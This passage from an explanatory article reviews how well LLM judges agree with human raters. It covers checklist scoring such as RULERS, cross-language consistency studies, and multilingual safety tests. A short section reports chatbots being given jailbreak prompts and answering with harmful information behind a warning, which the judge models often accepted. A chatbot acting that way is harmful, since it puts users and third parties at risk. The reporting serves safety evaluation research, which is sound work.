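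Agreement on safety is still low. On the smaller DICES set, human alpha was 0.20, and it dropped to 0.16 with either GPT-5.6 model and to 0.06 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found much closer agreement on toxicity. Ten recent reasoning models rated 521 sentences from 1 to 7, and 15 people rated each sentence. The models' average scores were typically within 0.16 points of the human average, whereas Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, was 0.82 points too low. With detailed prompts, the alpha between model and human average reached 0.94.

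The two results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used sentences that an LLM had written to cover varying levels of toxicity, and texts that vary so widely are easy to rank. Human raters of these sentences had an alpha of 0.68. In DICES, people judge a chatbot's reply in light of the preceding conversation, and they often disagree. A toxicity judge validated on the isolated sentences may therefore not agree with people when it is used to check a chatbot.

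Recent models do very well on concrete criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions about whether AI agents had met individual task requirements, with a kappa of about 0.90. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a contrast within single models between judging correctness and predicting human preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.84 on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, but 0.51 on MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people preferred. The evaluators also ranked differently on the two benchmarks.

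LLM judges partly agree with people about summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people preferred human-written summaries to those of five models 70% to 95% of the time. The same five models, acting as judges, also rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. The human advantage was smaller on coherence and conciseness, where several models' summaries scored the same or slightly higher. At least on content, these judges agreed with people more than GPT-4 did in the G-Eval study, where it preferred machine-written summaries even when people preferred human-written ones.

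### Breaking a judgment into a checklist

If evaluators are good at concrete questions, a vague quality can be broken down into a list of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in a rubric. With a holistic rubric, the evaluator gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, it scores each of several dimensions, and with an atomic rubric, it answers minimal yes-or-no questions. Checklist methods use atomic rubrics.

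For a summary of a news article, a checklist might replace "rate coherence from 1 to 5" with questions such as "Does the summary tell events in an order the reader can follow?" and "Is it clear what each pronoun refers to?". The evaluator answers yes or no to each question, and a script turns the answers into a score. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a software library for such methods, argues that yes-or-no answers avoid both the position bias of pairwise comparison and the subjectivity of a numerical scale. They also let a reader see which question a text failed.

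CheckEval is the best known of these methods. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), it starts from a predefined taxonomy and some seed questions, and an LLM helps expand them. Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) built a separate method, *Check-Eval*, and reported that it correlated more strongly with human ratings than G-Eval did.

An evaluator's answers to concrete questions still have to be combined into a score. Human raters don't necessarily give each item equal weight, and they may forgive a weak conclusion in an essay with a strong argument. LLM-Rubric trains a small network to predict an individual rater's score from the evaluator's answers.

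A checklist alone doesn't make an evaluator reliable. Hong and colleagues compared CheckEval with direct scoring, using four models on four datasets. CheckEval had the higher QWK in 9 of the 16 comparisons, sometimes by a very small margin. It had the lower QWK with all four models on essays by learners of English, which fits RAND's result for rubrics split into weighted parts.

### How RULERS marks an essay

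Hong and colleagues' method, RULERS, combines a checklist, a calibration step and a requirement to cite evidence. It does not train the model.

An LLM first converts the human rubric into a specification with the traits to judge, descriptions of the score levels, 20 checklist items, and a rule for what counts as evidence for each item. For example, an item about a claim needs a quoted sentence, and an item about organisation needs a passage. The software locks the specification and uses it for every text in the task, so the evaluator can't reinterpret the rubric from one essay to the next.

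The evaluator then reads an essay that the software has divided into numbered sentences and paragraphs. It marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites its evidence. A program checks that the quotations really occur where the evaluator located them. If $C_k$ is the set of items for trait $k$ and $d_j$ is the decision on item $j$, the share of available points is

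$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|} .$$

The software converts this share linearly to the trait's scale and rounds the result. For example, marks of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 on five items total 6 of 10 points, which gives $1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4$ on a scale from 1 to 6.

In the last step, calibration, Hong and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to 200 human-scored texts. Ridge regression adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, which helps avoid fitting a formula with many terms too closely to a few examples. The formula includes the trait scores, the length of the text and signals such as the evaluator's confidence, along with their squares and products. The penalty matters because the eight inputs for ASAP 2.0 produce 44 terms, which is a lot for 200 essays.

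Regression tends to predict marks too close to the average, and QWK is sensitive to that. RULERS therefore matches the two distributions. Write $z$ for the regression's output, $F_Z$ for the share of calibration texts at or below a given output, and $F_Y$ for the same share of human marks. Before rounding, the final mark is

$$\hat y = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big) .$$

An essay whose output lies at the 70th percentile of the calibration essays gets the mark at the 70th percentile of the human marks.

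Hong and colleagues traced one essay from ASAP 2.0 through all of this. The pupil had read a text about Luke, who travelled with the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that took help overseas after the Second World War, and had to persuade others to join. The official rubric gives one overall mark from 1 to 6, and the LLM had turned it into four traits. These are some of the decisions:

| Checklist item | Decision | Evidence cited |
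|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 2 | The sentence telling readers to "defineatly join" |
| Uses relevant evidence from the source | 2 | A quotation about becoming more aware of other countries' needs |
| Explains how the evidence supports the position | 1 | The paragraph around that quotation |
| Keeps an overall focused flow | 1 | Phrases from the introduction and conclusion, with a note calling the progression formulaic |
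| Controls grammar and spelling | 1 | "oppurtunity of a lifetime" |

The checker accepted all eight pieces of evidence in the trace. The trait scores were 4 for position, 4 for evidence, 3 for organisation and 3 for language. Their average is 3.5, which could round to 3 or 4. The calibration formula used these scores, the essay's length, a confidence of 0.85 and the remaining signals to produce a 4, the same mark the human rater gave.

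A single illustrative essay can't establish accuracy, but it shows the limits of the evidence check. The program can confirm that the pupil wrote "oppurtunity", but not that this kind of error deserves a 1 rather than a 0, or that the quotation about other countries supports the argument. The model still makes those judgments, though a teacher reviewing the mark would know which parts of the essay to check.

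### How much comes from calibration

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four English datasets. Besides ASAP 2.0 they used SummHF, which has human scores for summaries, and DREsS, which has essays by learners of English. WebNLG, the remaining one, has short texts that programs generated from structured data. The QWK values for the largest closed model and the smallest open one they tried are:

| Dataset | Model | Direct scoring | CheckEval | RULERS |
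|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| SummHF | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| SummHF | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| DREsS | GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| DREsS | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| WebNLG | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| WebNLG | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Under direct scoring, the 8-billion-parameter model was far behind GPT-4o on the ASAP 2.0 essays, but with RULERS it nearly caught up. On the DREsS essays, the two were level, given the margins of error. These results are good evidence that a small model can score essays well if someone structures the work for it. On SummHF, the same small model reached only 0.21, below the simpler checklist, so the benefit didn't carry over from essays to summaries.

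The table also flatters RULERS. It had 200 human-scored examples to learn the human scale from, and the other methods had none. Hong and colleagues recognised this and ran a control with GPT-4o-mini, in which the other methods' final scores went through the same regression and distribution matching:

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
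| ASAP 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SummHF | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DREsS | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| WebNLG | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

On both essay datasets, calibrating the direct scores closes about a third of the gap between direct scoring and RULERS. On the other two datasets, it closes more than half, and the difference between RULERS and a calibrated CheckEval is within the margin of error. So RULERS has a clear advantage on the essay datasets and at most a small one on the other two.

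Even the essay comparison isn't quite fair. The calibration for direct scoring used only the final score, which has six possible values on ASAP 2.0. Calibration can relabel those values, but it can't separate two essays that received the same one. The calibration for RULERS used four trait scores, confidence signals and essay length. Longer school essays tend to get higher marks, so length alone could account for some of the difference. A better control would add length and confidence to the direct score before calibrating it.

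Hong and colleagues' ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't settle the matter. With GPT-4o-mini on ASAP 2.0, QWK fell from 0.71 to 0.68 without the locked checklist, 0.68 without the evidence requirement and 0.66 without distribution matching. The reduced versions have standard errors between 0.04 and 0.06, so none of these drops can be distinguished from noise. All the reduced versions still score well above calibrated direct scoring (0.54), and all keep the regression on several inputs. I suspect the regression accounts for much of that advantage, but no ablation removes it.

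The number of human-scored examples matters more on some tasks than others. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS reached 0.69 with 50 examples. On SummHF, it reached 0.28 with 50 examples and 0.34 with 100, while calibrated direct scoring reached 0.36 and 0.37.

### The evaluator or the recipe

RULERS carries over to new tasks only partly. The model and procedure stay the same, but each task needs its own checklist and calibration. A checklist for argumentative essays can't be used to judge text generated from a database, and a calibration formula fitted to marks from 1 to 6 can't produce marks from 3 to 15. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a substantially different domain or scoring convention may require a new checklist and calibration, and they leave the transfer of checklists and formulas between related tasks to future work. Their experiments therefore test the procedure for building evaluators,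 but not whether an evaluator built for one task works on another.

The recipe's results also vary a lot, even from one set of essays to another. GPT-4o with RULERS reached 0.71 on one set and 0.54 on another, so a board that used the recipe couldn't assume either figure would hold for its own essays.

Changes within a task could also cause problems. Each calibration used examples from the same dataset as the test. An examination board might, for example, fit the formula to long essays and then ask for essays half as long the next year. If the formula gives longer essays higher scores, it may mark the new essays down even though they are the requested length. Fine-tuned evaluators have a related problem with data unlike their training examples.

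The checklist depends on how an LLM interprets the rubric. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. GPT-4o kept any traits the rubric already had and added almost no unsupported items, but the evidence rules varied between conversions. For SummHF, the number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged about 12 of 20, with a standard deviation of 7. Two boards with the same rubric could therefore end up with quite different checklists, even if each board's checklist stayed the same from one essay to the next.

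Human scores remain the main requirement, and the 200 used for calibration can't also serve as an independent check. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts are often enough for that check. In simulations with a known right answer, their test passed 88% of the evaluators that were better than the human raters when given 100 texts and 98% when given 200, while passing fewer than 5% of the worse ones. On the real datasets, the models that passed with 300 texts typically needed about 110. The test requires at least three human ratings per text and raters who agree reasonably well. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when human agreement is very low. For the Swahili essays, 200 marks for calibration and three for each of 100 more essays would total 500 human marks. A different kind of writing task could require another 500.

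## Whether the same text gets the same score in another language

An examination board whose evaluator works on English essays may want to use it on Swahili essays without paying for another 500 human marks. To do that, it needs an evaluator that gives a text the same score in any language and whose scores on Swahili texts match those of Swahili-speaking teachers. The first property, cross-language consistency, is easier to study because it requires only texts that exist in several languages.

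### The same correct answers in 25 languages

Later studies start from a test that Fu and Liu (2025) ran in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They used five datasets with the same content in several languages, ranging from 4 languages for dialogue to 18 for summaries, and covering 25 languages in total. The LLMs judged the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would accept every one.

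Suppose an item has a passage about a bridge, a question about the day it closed, and the answer "Monday". The judge is given the English, German and Hindi versions in separate calls, each with instructions in English. If it accepts the answer in English but rejects it in Hindi, the judge is inconsistent. Fu and Liu treated each language as a rater and computed Fleiss' kappa across them, separately for yes-or-no verdicts and for grades from 1 to 5.

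They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically to work in many languages. Newer models have replaced all five. The table gives the share of answers each model accepted, followed by the kappa.

| Model | Questions on a passage (XQuAD) | Mathematics (MGSM) | Translation (WMT23) | Dialogue (XDailyDialog) | Summaries (WikiLingua) |
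|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 97%, 0.30 | 56%, 0.19 | 93%, 0.13 | 87%, 0.38 | 90%, 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79%, 0.07 | 64%, 0.10 | 54%, 0.15 | 75%, 0.24 | 60%, 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93%, 0.36 | 76%, 0.26 | 92%, 0.08 | 78%, 0.31 | 68%, 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98%, 0.14 | 75%, 0.19 | 94%, 0.13 | 83%, 0.21 | 56%, 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 92%, 0.37 | 85%, 0.24 | 86%, 0.17 | 80%, 0.37 | 66%, 0.54 |

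Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, and later papers repeat that number. It is somewhat high, since the 25 values in the table average 0.24 and the corresponding values for grades average 0.17.

Verdicts in European languages were the most consistent with those in English. On the passage questions, Cohen's kappa between the English verdicts and the Spanish or German ones ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Kappa was much lower for low-resource languages. For example, it was 0.002 between Llama's Telugu and English verdicts on mathematics. Fu and Liu suggest that European languages were more consistent because they resemble English and because the models' training data contain more text in them.

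Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Consistency showed no steady trend across versions of Qwen-2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version beat the largest on translation. The 32-billion version of Aya was more consistent than the smaller versions, but only slightly on translation.

Multilingual training didn't clearly help either. Aya's yes-or-no kappas average 0.27, the same as Qwen's and below GPT-4o's 0.34. Fu and Liu conclude that such training may not directly improve multilingual judging. Aya alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, since it has less than half of Qwen's parameters and differs from it in many other ways. Aya also did especially badly on mathematics, which Fu and Liu attribute to weak mathematical training. And its developers trained it to follow instructions in many languages, which is different from training a model on scored examples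 in those languages.

Changes to the prompt mattered somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised kappa on the passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32. Kappa fell to 0.22 when the prompt still asked for an explanation but replaced the general rubric with detailed rules for each grade.

### What a low kappa means when nearly every verdict is the same

GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the passage answers, but its kappa on them is only 0.14. A judge that marks almost every answer correct can't often give conflicting verdicts, so the low kappa needs explaining.

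Write $a$ for the share of all verdicts that accept the answer. With two possible verdicts, the chance agreement is $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which equals $1-2a(1-a)$. Putting that into Fleiss' formula and solving for the raw agreement $\bar P$ gives

$$\bar P = 1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\kappa_F) .$$

This calculation is not Fu and Liu's own. It rearranges the formula and inserts their published numbers, on the assumption that nearly every answer received a usable verdict in every language. For GPT-3.5 on the passage questions,

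$$\bar P = 1 - 2(0.9767)(0.0233)(1-0.1399) \approx 0.96 .$$

For any two languages, then, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict about 96% of the time. The highest kappa in the table is GPT-4o's 0.54 on summaries, where it accepted 65.57% of the texts:

$$\bar P = 1 - 2(0.6557)(0.3443)(1-0.5424) \approx 0.79 .$$

So the judge with the much higher kappa agreed with itself less often. When 98% of verdicts are acceptances, chance produces about 95% agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it depends on only the remaining 5 points. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), a study of prompts in 27 languages, reports that its kappas fell towards zero in the same way.

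Kappa still provides information that raw agreement obscures. The same formula gives $(1-a)+a\kappa_F$ as the probability that an answer rejected in one language is also rejected in another. The table shows both quantities for some of the 25 combinations.

| Judge and task | Accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages | Rejection repeated in a second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 98% | 0.14 | 96% | 16% |
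| GPT-4o, passage questions | 92% | 0.37 | 91% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, translation | 92% | 0.08 | 87% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85% | 0.24 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, passage questions | 79% | 0.07 | 69% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, summaries | 56% | 0.17 | 59% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, translation | 54% | 0.15 | 58% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 rarely rejected an answer, but it accepted about 84% of the answers it rejected in one language when they were in another. Its rejections had little to do with the content of the answer. This is a serious fault for a company that uses an LLM judge to decide which chatbot replies a person should review, and the company would miss it if it looked only at a figure of 96% agreement.

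Much of Fu and Liu's finding therefore holds. The implied raw agreement averages 78% across all 25 combinations and 82% for GPT-4o alone. Because every answer was a reference answer, a disagreement between two languages normally means that at least one verdict was wrong, so a disagreement rate of about one in five is high. Some of the low kappas are not due to lopsided verdicts. Llama accepted about half of the translations, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and its verdicts in two languages matched only 58% of the time.

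Comparisons between kappas are less reliable. Fu and Liu note that GPT-3.5's kappas are typically about half of GPT-4o's, but on the passage questions GPT-3.5 gave matching verdicts more often. Their results on model size and low-resource languages call for the same caution, because a change in kappa may reflect a change in how many answers the judge accepted. The Telugu result on mathematics looks solid unless Llama accepted or rejected almost everything in Telugu, since it accepted only 64% of the mathematics answers overall.

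Another weakness of the kappas for grades is that Fleiss' kappa ignores how far apart two grades are. GPT-4o's average grade on the passage questions was 4.57, so many of its disagreements there were probably between a 4 and a 5.

A bigger gap is that the test includes no wrong answers. Fu and Liu left them out because matching wrong answers in many languages are hard to obtain. As a result, a judge that accepted every answer in Bengali would look excellent in this test but be useless in practice.

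### Customer-support dialogues in three related languages

Most evaluators are used to compare systems, so a shift in all the scores does no harm if the ranking stays the same. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) tested whether rankings hold across languages. They had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical settings, such as the type of company, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model and language for grammar, readability, fluency and coherence.

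A fifth measure, label recovery, asked the judge to work out the original settings from the finished conversation. Chung and Freienthal ranked the six models in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The paper's appendix gives these values:

| Quality | Estonian and Finnish | Estonian and Hungarian | Finnish and Hungarian |
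|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Readability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Label recovery | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Chung and Freienthal conclude that judgments of surface quality carry over between these languages and judgments of coherence don't. The conclusion about surface quality is well supported, but the one about coherence isn't, because the paper's coherence figures contradict one another. The main text gives −0.17 for Finnish and Hungarian, while the appendix gives 0.28 and describes the ranking as stable.

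The published average scores suggest a third answer, that coherence rankings are similar across languages. In all three languages, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 take the top two places for coherence, Llama-3.3-70B comes third, Mixtral comes fourth, and Command-R and Llama-3.1-8B take the last two places. Kendall's tau, calculated from those averages, is between 0.83 and 0.87 for every pair of languages, about as high as for fluency. Unless someone reconciles these numbers, the study doesn't establish that coherence rankings are inconsistent across languages.

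Label recovery does produce different rankings, but it is weak evidence about judging. In a check on Finnish, six judges were about 57% accurate at telling whether the support agent was a human or a bot, and about 50% accurate at telling whether the agent was junior or senior. Both questions have two answers, so guessing would do almost as well. The settings may not show in the conversations. Chung and Freienthal note that the judge had similar trouble in English, which suggests a problem with the task more than with the language. The check can't show that a different judge would have given the same coherence scores, because it covered only label recovery.

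This design has a limit that Fu and Liu's lacks, because each model wrote new conversations in Estonian and Finnish instead of translating the same ones. A model that is good at Finnish and poor at Estonian ought therefore to change rank. Chung and Freienthal used automatic measures to check that the content was similar, but they accept that those measures could miss real differences in coherence.

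The level of the scores did change a great deal. Mixtral's grammar averaged 1.63 out of 4 in Estonian, 2.32 in Finnish and 3.97 in English. Mixtral may write bad Estonian, or GPT-5-mini may be harsh on it, and the scores can't tell these apart. Three native speakers rated 100 of the Estonian conversations and found most of them coherent but unnatural, with phrases that seemed to come from English. They agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. (They called about 84% of the conversations coherent, so lopsided verdicts probably lower that first kappa too.)

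Translating the judge's instructions into Estonian changed its average scores by at most about a tenth of a point, so the language of the instructions wasn't the problem, at least for this judge.

### Switching between English and Chinese

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) used real translations and included wrong answers. Yin started with LLMBar, a JUDGE-BENCH dataset of 419 instructions, each with two answers and a label showing which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated everything into Chinese and also produced a mixed version, in which the Chinese text keeps some English terms, as Chinese technical writing often does. Four judges then compared each pair of answers in every version and in both orders.

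| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Correct in mixed text | Verdict changes, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |

(A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy columns.)

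All four judges did best in English, though the losses in other languages were modest. One can calculate from the published rates that about 10% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts changed from right to wrong in Chinese, while about 4% changed from wrong to right. For DeepSeek, the figures are roughly 7% and 4%. Some of the changes are therefore noise on difficult items, and the rest are a real loss of accuracy.

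For comparison with the 11% to 14% change, swapping the order of the two answers in English changed 12.1% of verdicts on average. Translating the whole comparison into Chinese therefore affected verdicts about as much as swapping the answers. Answer order also mattered more when the text wasn't all in English, changing 14.9% of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. Gemini was the worst affected, rising from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text.

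Yin also tested whether judges favour English by showing them a good answer in English next to its Chinese translation. The right verdict is a tie, which the judges gave in 82% to 98% of cases. When they chose one version, it was more often the Chinese. Claude Haiku, for example, picked Chinese 15.0% of the time and English 2.6%. So a simple preference for English doesn't explain the judges' lower accuracy in Chinese.

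The translations are the weak point of the study. If a translator corrects a mistake in the worse answer, the original label becomes wrong, and a sound verdict can be counted as the judge's error. Yin told the translator, GPT-4.1 mini, to keep every error and ran an automatic check for missing text and changed numbers, which flagged 19 items. With those items removed, the judges still changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts. But no bilingual person checked the meaning, and an instruction about English vocabulary may lose its meaning in translation. The true effect of language could be somewhat smaller than the figures in the table.

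The same difficulty would be worse with school essays. A board could translate marked English essays into Swahili and check whether the evaluator's scores change, which would be a cheap way to catch a bad evaluator before paying any teachers. But a translator would have to replace a misspelling such as "oppurtunity" with a comparable Swahili one or leave it out, so the test can cover a pupil's argument and use of evidence, but hardly spelling or grammar.

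### Using verdicts from several models or languages

To reduce inconsistency, Fu and Liu had Llama, Qwen and Aya judge each text and took the majority verdict. The vote had a higher kappa than the least consistent of the three models in 8 of 10 settings, often by more than 0.1. It had a higher kappa than the most consistent model in only 2, both with yes-or-no verdicts. Voting therefore protects against unknowingly picking the worst model, but someone who can find out which model is best for a task should use that model.

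*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) uses disagreements between languages to revise the verdict. Its method, a self-evolving multilingual judge, doesn't change the model's parameters. The judge first translates the item into other languages and gives a verdict with a reason in each of four languages. If the verdicts differ, the method adds them all to the prompt with their reasons, and the judge decides again. The process stops when at least 80% of the pairs of verdicts match, or after three rounds. With four verdicts, a single differing verdict lowers the figure to 50%, so in effect the judge continues until all four agree or it reaches the round limit.

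Unlike Fu and Liu's earlier test, this one had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model:

| Task | Judging once | Reconsidering in one language | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
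| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

Part of the gain comes from thinking again (the middle column), but on most tasks the other languages add at least as much. Stronger models improved too. On cause and effect, GPT-4.1 rose from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%. The small model gained more in low- and medium-resource languages, including Swahili, than in Italian and Chinese.

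Fu and Lu's explanation is that different languages bring out different correct judgments. Their evidence is that accuracy rises as they add languages, if an item counts as solved when the verdict in any one language is right. This is weak evidence when verdicts are yes or no, because whenever two languages disagree, one of them must be right, so accuracy would rise even if the extra verdicts were random. With a majority vote across languages, the small model scored only 49% on XCOPA, no better than guessing and well below its score from judging once. Poor translations may partly explain this, since the small model also did the translating.

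The study's consistency figures are hard to accept as they stand. GPT-4.1 was right in 94.6% of its first verdicts on story endings. Verdicts in two languages can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they could differ on at most about 11% of items. With right and wrong answers balanced, kappa would then have to be at least 0.78, but the paper reports 0.29. Perhaps Fu and Lu computed kappa on whether each verdict was right, not on the verdict itself. Nearly all the values would then be the same, and this imbalance would again explain the low kappa. The accuracy figures don't depend on how kappa was computed, and they are a better reason to take the method seriously.

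The method takes a lot of computation, because each text needs up to a dozen verdicts as well as the translations. It was also tested only on questions with one correct answer, whereas an essay has no single correct mark. Making a judge's marks agree across languages could just as easily lead to agreement on a wrong mark.

### Safety judgments compared with people in ten languages

A judge that is equally lenient in every language passes any test of consistency across languages. Fu and Liu cite a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues, which found that LLM evaluators in multilingual settings tended to give higher scores than human raters did. Only human ratings in the language concerned can reveal such an error.

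An international network of government AI safety institutes has collected LLM and human judgments of the same chatbot replies in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* announced the joint test in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to talk them out of their safety rules (jailbreaks). A third model, which the institutes don't name, judged whether each reply was acceptable, and then people fluent in the language made the same judgment.

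The judge and the people disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. This doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which judges do worse in languages with fewer resources, because Japanese has far more text available than Swahili.

The order of the languages may not reflect how well the judge works in each one. Each institute used its own annotators, and most languages had only a few, so a strict Japanese team would produce the same result as a judge that scores Japanese badly. The prompts also differed. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese set contained none. Despite the low disagreement rate in Cantonese, the annotators described the judge as the most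 problematic part of the exercise. They complained, among other things, that it accepted replies encouraging harmful ideas as long as they gave no detailed steps, and that it did not account for regional context.

The percentages can also look better than they are because people accepted most of the replies, a problem related to the one with kappa. They found about 85% of one model's replies acceptable and 74% of the other's, so a judge that accepted every reply without reading it would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time on average. The 18.9% disagreement rate for Japanese is only about two points lower, which is very poor.

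Most disagreements arose when the chatbot opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the reply. In one example, a user had a lock of hair belonging to a named man and asked about testing its DNA. The chatbot explained what the test requires and advised consulting a professional. The judge rated this acceptable because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead. The same thing happened in English, where privacy questions caused the most disagreement. Part of the apparent language problem is therefore a general weakness in judging replies that combine warnings with harmful information, and a better prompt might reduce it in every language.

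A later exercise by the same network tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered nine languages and used two LLM judges. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the annotators and missed inconsistencies in what the agent did. The annotators could refer to the judges' evaluations when making their own, so independent ratings might have differed even more.

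### Summaries and essays in other languages

Scores for writing quality are closer to what the examination board needs than safety verdicts, which are mostly yes or no, but human ratings of quality outside English are scarcer. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compares LLM evaluators with human ratings of summaries in two languages and six subject areas. GPT-4o's agreement with people varied least between languages and subjects. Qwen-2.5-72B stood out at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, but no model was best at everything. Models that wrote better summaries also tended to evaluate them better, with a correlation of 0.71, which supports the argument that judging draws on the same abilities as writing. The paper advises against relying on a single model because results differed considerably between qualities,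 subjects and languages.

Results for more specialised summaries are worse. The survey by Doğruöz and colleagues includes a study of headnotes, the short summaries that accompany court decisions. Lawyers and an LLM judge scored them with the same rubric, and their overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.26. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.30 on checkable details, such as the legal articles involved, and 0.07 on clarity and coherence. The overall correlation is about half of what G-Eval reached on English news summaries, but the gap isn't necessarily due to language, because law is a harder subject and lawyers may be stricter readers.

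The survey also lists a 2025 study that used models from three companies as judges without any human check. Another study it lists found that LLM judges were weaker than human annotators, especially at understanding cultural common sense and interpreting fluency and ambiguity. These weaknesses would matter when scoring a school essay that uses a proverb or refers to a local custom, and a translated test set or a consistency check would probably not reveal them.

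It is still uncertain how far LLM evaluators' agreement with people drops in low-resource languages for this kind of writing. Mehrabi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which evaluators agreed less with people in languages with fewer resources, but their own human ratings outside English cover only translations, which, unlike most essays, can be compared with a source text.

BenGER's German legal cases are the closest task here to marking essays. Its judge agreed closely with human graders on solutions written by people, which shows that agreement can be high outside English on long, demanding texts. But there is plenty of German text for training models, and the solutions came from people writing about law, so the board couldn't count on similar agreement for pupils writing in Swahili.

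## What training a small evaluator gains, and where the gain stops

An examination board that can't find a reliable evaluator for Swahili essays could try to train one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. For an evaluator, each example pairs a text and a rubric with the judgment the model should produce. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make such judgments more likely. Getting enough examples is the hard part, because developers typically use tens or hundreds of thousands, and few boards have that many marked essays in any language. Most developers therefore have another LLM write some or all of the examples.

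### Writing answers to fit a score

Pombal and colleagues made the training data for M-Prometheus by choosing each score first and then asking for a text to match it. They started with 1,000 rubrics from Prometheus, an earlier English evaluator. For each rubric, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote instructions in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. It then wrote five answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, and explained each score in English. Half of the instructions also got a reference answer. This produced 10,000 direct-scoring examples per language.

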